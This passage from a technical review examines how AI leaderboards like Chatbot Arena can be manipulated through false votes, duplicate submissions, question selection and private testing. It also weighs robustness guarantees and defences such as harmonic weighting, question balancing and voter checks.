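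A second test sorted questions by whether they required creativity, specialist knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. The largest gain was 14 places. These categories probably contain far more votes than the rarer languages, so this result is better evidence that choosing questions can raise a model's rank.

#### The 45-place gain

The 45-place rise came from adding copies and then choosing questions, with no false votes. The largest rises from each step alone add up to 30 places. The 45-place rise was exceptional, as only 9 models rose by more than 10 places under the combined attack, fewer than under either voting method. Both steps repeat past results that favour the target, so the combined attack has the weaknesses of each.

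### The voting studies in the same unit

The three voting studies define a vote differently, so the table gives their results as the number of comparisons encountered divided by the number of votes already in the data.

| Study and attack | Comparisons encountered | Share of existing votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, target only | 24,000 | 1.4% | 129th to 125th |
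| The same, target only | 45,000 | 2.6% | 2nd to 1st |
| The same, target only | 206,000 | 12% | 5th to 1st |
| Min and colleagues, target only | 20,000 | 1.3% | 4 places on average |
| Min and colleagues, every comparison | 20,000 | 1.3% | 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues, every comparison | Up to 2,000 | 2% | 2 or 3 places for many models |
| Fleisig and colleagues, every comparison | Up to 10,000 | 10% | At most 20 places |

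The studies agree better than their abstracts suggest when attack size is measured in new comparisons per hundred existing votes. An attacker who sees one or two new comparisons per hundred votes can move a model by a few places, sometimes by ten. Moving a model from fifth place to first took far more comparisons.

The remaining differences are partly due to the choice of target. The targets in the tests by Min and colleagues started around 92nd place on average, where models tend to have fewer votes. Also, some results are averages and others are maximums. A gain of "up to 20 places" is the best result among 55 models, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker could do for a particular model.

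### Crowded scores and larger leaderboards

Fleisig and colleagues looked for features that made a model easy to promote. The strongest predictor for both false votes and added copies was the number of other models within 50 Elo points above it. For added copies, the next strongest was the gap to the next model up.

The regressions explained 52% to 66% of the variation in gains. That probably overstates their accuracy, because the researchers fitted 11 features to at most 55 models and measured the fit on those same models. The role of crowding is still easy to believe, since it follows from the definition of rank. Huang and colleagues found similar sensitivity among models with close scores when they removed real votes.

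Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from 25% to 200% of its original size and manipulated about 10% of the votes each time. The largest gain stayed roughly constant, so the number of false votes needed for a given gain grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest votes, as the influence formula also predicts. Manipulation by adding copies or choosing questions became slightly easier as the dataset grew.

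If the same proportion holds for the text leaderboard, a gain that takes 2,000 votes on a dataset of 100,000 would take 100,000 votes on one of 5 million. But 5 million is 25 times the size of the largest dataset in the test. The researchers also enlarged their data by repeating existing votes, which kept the number of models and the score gaps between them about the same. On a real leaderboard, new models can enter the same range of scores as votes accumulate, which would reduce the number of votes needed to gain each place.

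Smaller leaderboards are easier to manipulate. A company that wants to advertise the best model for code or search has to outweigh about 100,000 votes instead of 5 million.

### Submitting the same model twice

A company that submits an extra copy of its own model benefits from the lottery-ticket effect described earlier. Every existing model is also now compared with the copy. These added comparisons can help or hurt the company, but Hays and colleagues prove that they change any model's chance of ranking first by at most a constant divided by √s, where s is the number of votes per pair.

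Their main theorem states when the lucky chance outweighs the change in competition. Suppose that on leaderboards that matter to the company, both of these probabilities are at least δ:

- the chance that the model in question ranks first
- the chance that none of the company's models ranks first

Then, if there are enough models and enough votes per pair, submitting another copy raises the company's expected payoff. These conditions are in tension because luck matters less as votes accumulate, so the theorem applies mainly to near-ties, which are common at the top of AI leaderboards.

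If n companies have equally good models and one of them submits k copies while the others submit one each, its chance of ranking first is

k / (k + n − 1).

With ten companies, one that submits ten copies raises its chance from 10% to 53%.

To estimate the effect, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026, treated them as the models' true quality, and simulated new votes. They added one to five copies of each model and recorded the rank of the best copy. Some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. Each further copy helped, but by less than the one before.

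The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as those for coding and expert questions. Models with many close rivals gained most, as in the study by Fleisig and colleagues. Unlike that study, the simulation drew fresh votes for each copy instead of repeating old results. The gains still depend on companies being able to submit identical models, which a leaderboard could refuse if it recognised them.

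### Private testing of many versions

The copies in the study by Hays and colleagues all appear in public. A company gains another advantage if it can test many versions privately and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues argue that Chatbot Arena allowed this, and their paper started a public dispute with the leaderboard's operators. They disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

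"The Leaderboard Illusion" examined about 2 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, while Google had tested 10. Meta's total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images was included. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some organisations knew they could test privately.

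Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

#### Was the policy secret?

Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024. The version published by LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, does allow companies to test unreleased models under anonymous labels, receive the results privately and withdraw a model.

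However, in the same reply Arena promised that a future policy would state explicitly that every company may test several versions. Private testing was therefore public knowledge, but it was much less clear that companies could test many versions at once.

Arena also denies favouring large companies. It says that anyone may submit as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Applying the same rule to everyone still helps large companies more, because they have more versions to test.

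#### How many points is it worth?

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many versions of a model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. More versions can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two come from different simulations.

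Arena objects that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and that this spread determines the simulated result. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

A short calculation supports Arena's figure for versions of equal quality. A model's score has a standard error of about 6 Elo points after 3,000 votes against evenly matched, well-measured opponents. The best of 50 equally good versions will on average score about 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance would produce with 3,000 votes.

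The two sides are partly measuring different things. The spread in the simulation by Singh and colleagues can include real differences between versions. For example, one version may write in a style that voters prefer, and picking it produces a lasting gain. Arena regards this as a benefit because it thinks a good test should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that the best version for Arena's voters may not be the best for other users, and that a company without private tests has to choose a version without knowing which one voters prefer.

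At the top of a crowded leaderboard, an error of 11 points can be worth three or four places if places are 3 points apart. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. If the leaderboard also kept the original 3,000 votes, the error would by then have fallen to about 7 points, or two places.

#### A test on the live leaderboard

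Singh and colleagues also submitted models to the real website. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena points out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal quality. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the concern that a company could publish whichever copy scored higher by luck. With intervals of about ±21 points, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The gap of 38 points between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

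#### Training on the leaderboard's questions

Private versions also give a company more of the questions that visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues trained a model with a larger share of data from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how much the model would gain with human voters. Still, the experiment shows that training on such data can greatly improve performance on similar questions. Such training does not corrupt any votes, but it can raise a model's rank without improving the model as much at other tasks.

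### Known cases

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of false votes changing a major AI leaderboard. An anonymous internet user has claimed to have shifted the rankings to win bets on them, but the claim is unconfirmed.

The best-documented incident occurred in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena turned out to differ from the model that Meta had released to the public. The website's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version as a separate entry, released more than 2,000 comparison results and changed their policy.

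Arena's policy, as updated in April 2026, requires a company to confirm in writing that the model version it tested before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

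## How much corruption a ranking can withstand

A successful attack shows that a ranking is vulnerable, but a ranking that withstands one attack may still fail under a better one, so a guarantee of robustness has to cover every attack within a stated limit. Researchers have proved such guarantees for Bradley-Terry data, but only under strong assumptions about the honest comparisons and what the attacker controls.

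### False links in the comparison graph

Agarwal and colleagues assume that honest comparisons follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly. An attacker who knows the true scores and all the data alters, adds or deletes links in the comparison graph. To remove sampling error, suppose that each honest link summarises enough comparisons to give the exact winning probability.

Under these assumptions, the data determine the true scores if and only if, for every split of the items into two groups, the honest links between the groups outnumber the false ones.

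In one of the study's examples, five items have strengths of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and three links join the first two items to the other three. The attacker rewrites those three links to fit strengths of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12, which lifts the first item from last place to second. The links within each group need no changes because the ratios of strengths there stay the same. All the data then fit the false strengths exactly, so they contain no sign of tampering.

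If the attacker rewrites only half of the links between two groups, the rewritten links support the false scores, the rest support the true ones, and nobody can tell which half is genuine. In the running example each item has only two links, so one false link is enough to create this tie.

On a large random graph, where every pair is equally likely to have a link, the condition reduces to a limit for each item. The data almost certainly still determine the true scores if the attacker corrupts less than 25% of the links at every item, but above 25% the attacker can almost certainly prevent this. The figure comes from splitting the items into two equal groups, so that about half of each item's links cross the split. The attacker needs to corrupt just over half of those, or about a quarter of all the item's links.

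Other graphs withstand far less corruption. In the earlier example of two groups of 50 items joined by 50 links, an attacker can succeed while corrupting at most 2% of the links at any item. A website can reduce this risk by spreading comparisons over many pairs, but it then collects fewer votes on the closely matched pairs that decide the order.

*Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024) studies an adversary who adds only truthful comparisons but chooses which pairs receive them. Even these additions may cause methods designed for evenly spread comparisons to lose their guarantees, so the paper uses a weighted form of maximum likelihood.

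### Finding the false links

Even when the data determine the true scores, finding them by checking every split of the items into two groups is impractical, because 100 items can be split in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Agarwal and colleagues instead look for loops in which the links contradict each other. Bradley-Terry odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 6 to 1 for A over C. If the recorded odds between A and C are even, at least one of the three links must be false.

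A link that appears in many contradictory loops is probably false, although a single loop does not show which of its links is false. The algorithm gives every link a suspicion value between 0 and 1. The values must add up to at least 1 around each short contradictory loop and stay below a cap at each item, and the algorithm makes their total as small as possible. Standard software can solve this linear programme. The algorithm then deletes the links with high values, which may include some uncorrupted ones, and fits the rest with a variant of Rank Centrality.

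On random graphs, the algorithm provably works if the corrupted share of links at each item is at most

log d / (125 log n),

where n is the number of items and d is the average number of links per item. This is much stricter than 25%. Even if every pair has a link, the limit is 0.8%, so it permits no false links at all with fewer than 126 items. With 300 items it permits two per item. With 1,000 items and 50 links each, the limit is 0.45%, which is less than one link per item.

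Within the limit, the total error in the strengths, scaled to add up to 1, is at most a constant times

b² log b × √(log n / L),

where b is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest and L is the number of comparisons per link. Four times as many comparisons halve this bound. Known bounds for honest data depend on n and L in the same way, so protection within the limit costs at most a constant factor in accuracy.

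Agarwal and colleagues tested corruption far beyond the proven limit. They used 50 items with about eight links per item, corrupted between 5% and 25% of the links at each item, and ran 50 trials at each level. As corruption increased, the errors of maximum likelihood and an ordinary spectral method grew steadily, while the error after pruning stayed about the same until corruption became heavy. Pruning also did better on sushi and Irish election data. However, the simulated attackers followed fixed procedures and did not try to evade the algorithm, so the tests give weaker assurance than a theorem would.

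### Dishonest voters

A limit on false links helps little if a few dishonest people vote on every pair, because every link then contains some false votes. Datar and colleagues instead limit the share of voters who are malicious, meaning the coordinated and fully informed attackers described earlier.

Suppose honest voters prefer A to B 75% of the time, and 10% of all voters are malicious and always choose B. A's share of wins falls to 67.5%, and its lead shrinks from 191 Elo points to 127. Collecting more votes does not correct this, because the same share of them will come from malicious voters.

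Datar and colleagues prove a similar result for Rank Centrality. If malicious voters always choose the weaker item, then for some true scores the error stays above a fixed multiple of the share of malicious voters, no matter how much data is collected. The method's random walk is based on the shares of wins, so any bias in those shares carries over to the scores. Maximum likelihood has the same weakness, as the two-item example shows.

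With only one vote from each person, no method can remove this bias, because the votes look exactly like those of an honest population that prefers A 67.5% of the time. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes the general rule that if a fixed share of observations comes from an arbitrary source, the error cannot shrink to zero as the data grow. Datar and colleagues avoid this problem by asking each voter many questions.

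Their algorithm, Byzantine Spectral Ranking, takes one item at a time:

1. A random set of k voters compares the item with all d of its opponents.
2. The algorithm attaches a plus or minus sign to each opponent and adds up each voter's answers with those signs. It does this for every possible pattern of signs. One pattern might count wins over the first five opponents minus wins over the rest, which would expose voters who favour one group.
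3. For each pattern, it finds the median total, which stays close to the honest totals as long as most voters are honest.
4. If an unusually large number of voters are far from the median, it discards their votes on that item.

Rank Centrality then scores the items from the remaining votes.

Malicious voters can survive the filter by staying within the normal range of honest totals. That range grows roughly with √d, so with more opponents, a surviving voter can distort a smaller share of the d answers. For a faster version of the algorithm, the relative error in the strengths is at most

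480 × b^(5/2) × max( log n / k, √(log log n / log n) ).

This holds for any malicious share below one half, if k is large enough. At one half, no algorithm can succeed for all true scores, because half of the votes fit one set of scores and half fit another, and the data would look the same if the honest and malicious voters exchanged roles.

The error bound is informative only for unrealistically large data sets. For 200 items of almost equal strength and 100 voters per item, the bound is about 270, although an error of 1 would already make the scores worthless.

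Similarly, with 100 voters per item, the filter's theoretical threshold is too loose to exclude anyone until an item has 58 opponents, which means about 3 × 10¹⁷ sign patterns to check. The faster version checks the opponents in small groups, but Datar and colleagues calculate that its threshold excludes no one with fewer than about 10²¹ items.

Their simulations therefore used stricter thresholds, which the theorem does not cover. When 30% of voters always chose the weaker item, ordinary Rank Centrality produced an almost random order. The filter improved the results against all four strategies tested, and roughly halved the error under the most damaging one. On the sushi data, the filter improved the order only slightly, partly because five of the ten kinds had similar scores.

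This filter takes up honest voters' time, since each must compare one item with many others. The website also has to know which votes come from the same person. The Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters, so an outsider could not apply the filter to those data.

### Three attackers with the same number of votes

Suppose that 100 voters each judge all ten pairs of five equally good items. This gives 1,000 comparisons, 100 per pair, and each item wins about 200 of its 400 comparisons. Each of three attackers controls 100 comparisons and wants to promote the same target.

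| Attacker | Links with false results | Voters with false results | Target's wins out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dishonest voters | 10 of 10 | 10 of 100 | 220 |
| An intruder who gives the target every win over one rival | 1 of 10 | About 50 of 100 | 250 |
| An intruder who reverses 25 of the target's losses to each rival, using a different voter each time | 4 of 10 | 100 of 100 | 300 |

The first attacker stays within the limit on dishonest voters, because 10% is well below half, but exceeds the limit on corrupted links, because all ten links contain false results.

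When the intruder rewrites one pair, any division of the five items into two groups still leaves at least three honest links and at most one false link between the groups, so with enough comparisons per link the data still determine the true scores. But about half of the voters seem to have voted falsely, which is too many for the voter guarantee to hold.

Neither guarantee covers the last attacker, who corrupts every link at the target and one vote from every voter. A guarantee based on the total number of false results covers all three attackers, but it protects only large leads. Every pair has the same number of comparisons, so the order follows the win totals. One flip changes the difference between two totals by at most 2, so an attacker with 100 flips cannot reverse a lead of more than 200 wins.

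### Breakdown points for ballots

A breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that must be corrupted to force a given change in the result. One extreme value can move an average any distance, but moving a median arbitrarily far requires corrupting about half of the data. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to ballots in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*. They study attacks on the Kemeny ranking, which acts as a median because it has the smallest average Kendall tau distance from the ballots, and calculate a separate breakdown point for each size of change.

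Suppose that 51 voters submit the ballot A, B, C and 49 submit B, A, C. An attacker can put B first by replacing two ballots, but must replace 51 to lift C out of last place. The amount of corruption a ranking can withstand therefore depends on which part of it the attacker wants to change.

In one of the study's examples, with four items, corrupting less than 5% of the data reverses the order of more than half of the pairs. The published formula counts each replaced ballot twice, once for the ballot removed and once for the ballot added. If two items split the vote 60–40, replacing 10% of the ballots produces a tie, but the formula gives 20%. Without the double counting, the four-item attack needs less than 2.5% of the ballots.

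Goibert and colleagues propose allowing ties. Their method, Downward Merge, starts from the Kemeny ranking and groups neighbouring items if voters' preferences between them are close enough to 50–50. With a threshold of 5 percentage points, A and B in the example above share first place. B's supporters must then replace seven ballots instead of two to put B alone at the top. In tests with four items, some using ballots drawn from random Plackett-Luce models, merging made the ranking much more robust in near-tied cases and barely increased its average distance from the ballots.

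The ranking no longer shows which of two close items is ahead. With a threshold of 50 points, every item ties, which makes the ranking useless even though no attack can change it.

The study's main measure also does not count attacks that only break a tie. If A's supporters replace five ballots, A takes first place alone and the measure shows no damage, although a company seeking sole first place would consider the attack a success.

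A leaderboard could use Huang and colleagues' deletion search to decide which models to show as tied, but the search cannot prove that the remaining places are safe.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) applies breakdown points to networks in which each computer holds one ballot and repeatedly averages its data with others. The consensus stays the same as long as the share of computers with false ballots is below a threshold that depends on the ballots.

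These results do not carry over directly to a Plackett-Luce fit, where last place on a long ballot has extra weight. *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification* (2019) modifies the Plackett-Luce fit itself. Its method, CoarsenRank, combines the ballots with a prior assumption about the scores, and raises the likelihood of the ballots to the power

α / (α + N),

where N is the number of ballots and the analyst chooses α. With 1,000 ballots and α = 100, the power is 0.09, so all the ballots together count as much as 91 would in an ordinary fit.

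This makes the fit more conservative when honest voters depart somewhat from the model. It offers little protection against an attacker, because it reduces the weight of honest and false ballots equally. Without the prior assumption, it would not change the best-fitting scores.

### Harmonic weighting

Fleisig and colleagues propose a defence against added models that borrows from elections in Nauru, which use a harmonic version of the Borda count in which place r earns 1/r points. If a ballot ranks A first and B second, inserting ten clones between them raises A's lead only from 0.5 to 0.92 points. Under the ordinary Borda count, the same clones raise it from 1 point to 11.

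Voters on AI leaderboards rarely compare every model, so there are no complete ballots to count. Fleisig and colleagues instead rank the models by their head-to-head results and multiply the wins of the model in place r by

(1 − β) + β/r.

With β = 0 this is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and with β = 1 the weighting is fully harmonic. The table shows the results when an attacker adds ten copies of the most helpful model to the data set of 55 models. The last column follows from the reported Kendall tau coefficients.

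| β | Largest gain in places | Average best gain | Kendall tau coefficient with the ordinary ranking | Pairs reordered without any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 | 0 of 1,485 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 | about 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 | about 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. But the average best gain rises slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, so the weighting limits extreme cases without making a typical model harder to promote. A value of 0.5 seems a better compromise because it is the only setting in the table that lowers both figures, and it reorders half as many pairs. Either choice needs testing on other data, since the researchers compared the settings on a single data set.

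The weighting also distorts the scores. If the original data fit Bradley-Terry exactly, multiplying a model's wins by a weight adds the logarithm of that weight to its score. At β = 0.75, the first-placed model has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.625, which gives the leader an extra 82 Elo points over the second. If the two models were equally good, the leader would appear to beat the other 62% of the time.

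This bonus could give attackers a new target. If false votes swapped the two models in the head-to-head ranking, the bonus would go to the other model and the gap between them would change by 163 points. That ranking, as defined in the study's appendix, depends on how many other models each one beats, so a few false votes in an almost even pairing might be enough to cause the swap. Fleisig and colleagues tested the weighting only against added models and leave its effect on false voting to future work.

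They also suggest the simpler rule of stopping companies from submitting many similar models at once. This would inconvenience companies with good reasons to compare several versions.

### Balancing the questions

Harmonic weighting does not address attackers who choose favourable questions. To counter them, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping questions, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight however many votes it receives.

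Equal weights can distort a ranking even without an attack. In the earlier example, a target that won 80% of the time in Hungarian and 50% otherwise led by 21 Elo points. If Hungarian and all other questions each count for half, the target's weighted share of wins is 65% and its lead grows to 108 points. Fixing Hungarian's weight at 10%, its share in normal use, would keep the lead at 21 points even if an attacker flooded the website with Hungarian questions.

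Small groups can also become easy targets. If 100,000 votes fall into 40 equally weighted languages, each vote in a language with only 20 votes has 125 times the weight of an average vote. A website could merge small groups or cap the weight of each vote, though speakers of rare languages would then have less influence.

The same study outlines a method that needs no fixed groups. It measures how similar questions and answers are, and blends the scores of similar items so that each additional comparison of the same kind has less effect. Fleisig and colleagues have not tested the method, and they warn that calculating all the similarities may require a lot of computation. The method could also reduce the influence of honest users who happen to ask similar questions.

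### Checking voters

When *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* appeared in 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for identifying malicious users. It was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that separate people from programs. The study estimates an attacker's costs as

(accounts × cost per account) + (actions × cost per action) + (cost of learning to recognise the target).

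Requiring logins raises the cost of each account, rate limits increase the number of accounts an attacker needs, and CAPTCHAs raise the cost of each action. With a limit of 100 comparisons per account, the attack that moved the top model to second place after 35,000 comparisons would need 350 accounts.

All three measures also burden honest voters. The study suggests a simple rate limit set at the median user's activity, but about half of honest users would reach it. Logins may discourage people who value anonymity, and those who stay may use the website differently, so the ranking would reflect different preferences.

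A website can also reject or down-weight questions that someone has already asked. The study estimates that this would cost an attacker about $2.20 per question, because each new question requires a new way to recognise the target's answers. For 35,000 comparisons, that comes to $77,000, compared with $440 without defences. However, many honest people ask the same common questions, and their votes would count for less.

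Anomaly detection compares each person's votes with the pattern expected from honest users. The study flags a voter if an honest user would produce a record that unusual less than 1% of the time. That threshold would wrongly flag about 10,000 in a million honest voters. People with specialist knowledge or unusual tastes would be at greatest risk, although their votes may be especially informative.

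In simulations, the test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but it missed those who followed the public ranking. The study therefore added small errors to the published scores, so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Larger errors made attackers easier to catch but also put more models in the wrong order on the public leaderboard.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, and preventing users from viewing many comparisons without voting. The second rule makes it harder for attackers to wait for their target to appear, but it also pushes honest visitors to vote when they have no clear preference. If 30% of votes became coin tosses, a model that should win 75% of the time would win only 67.5%, the same drop that 10% malicious voters caused in the earlier example.
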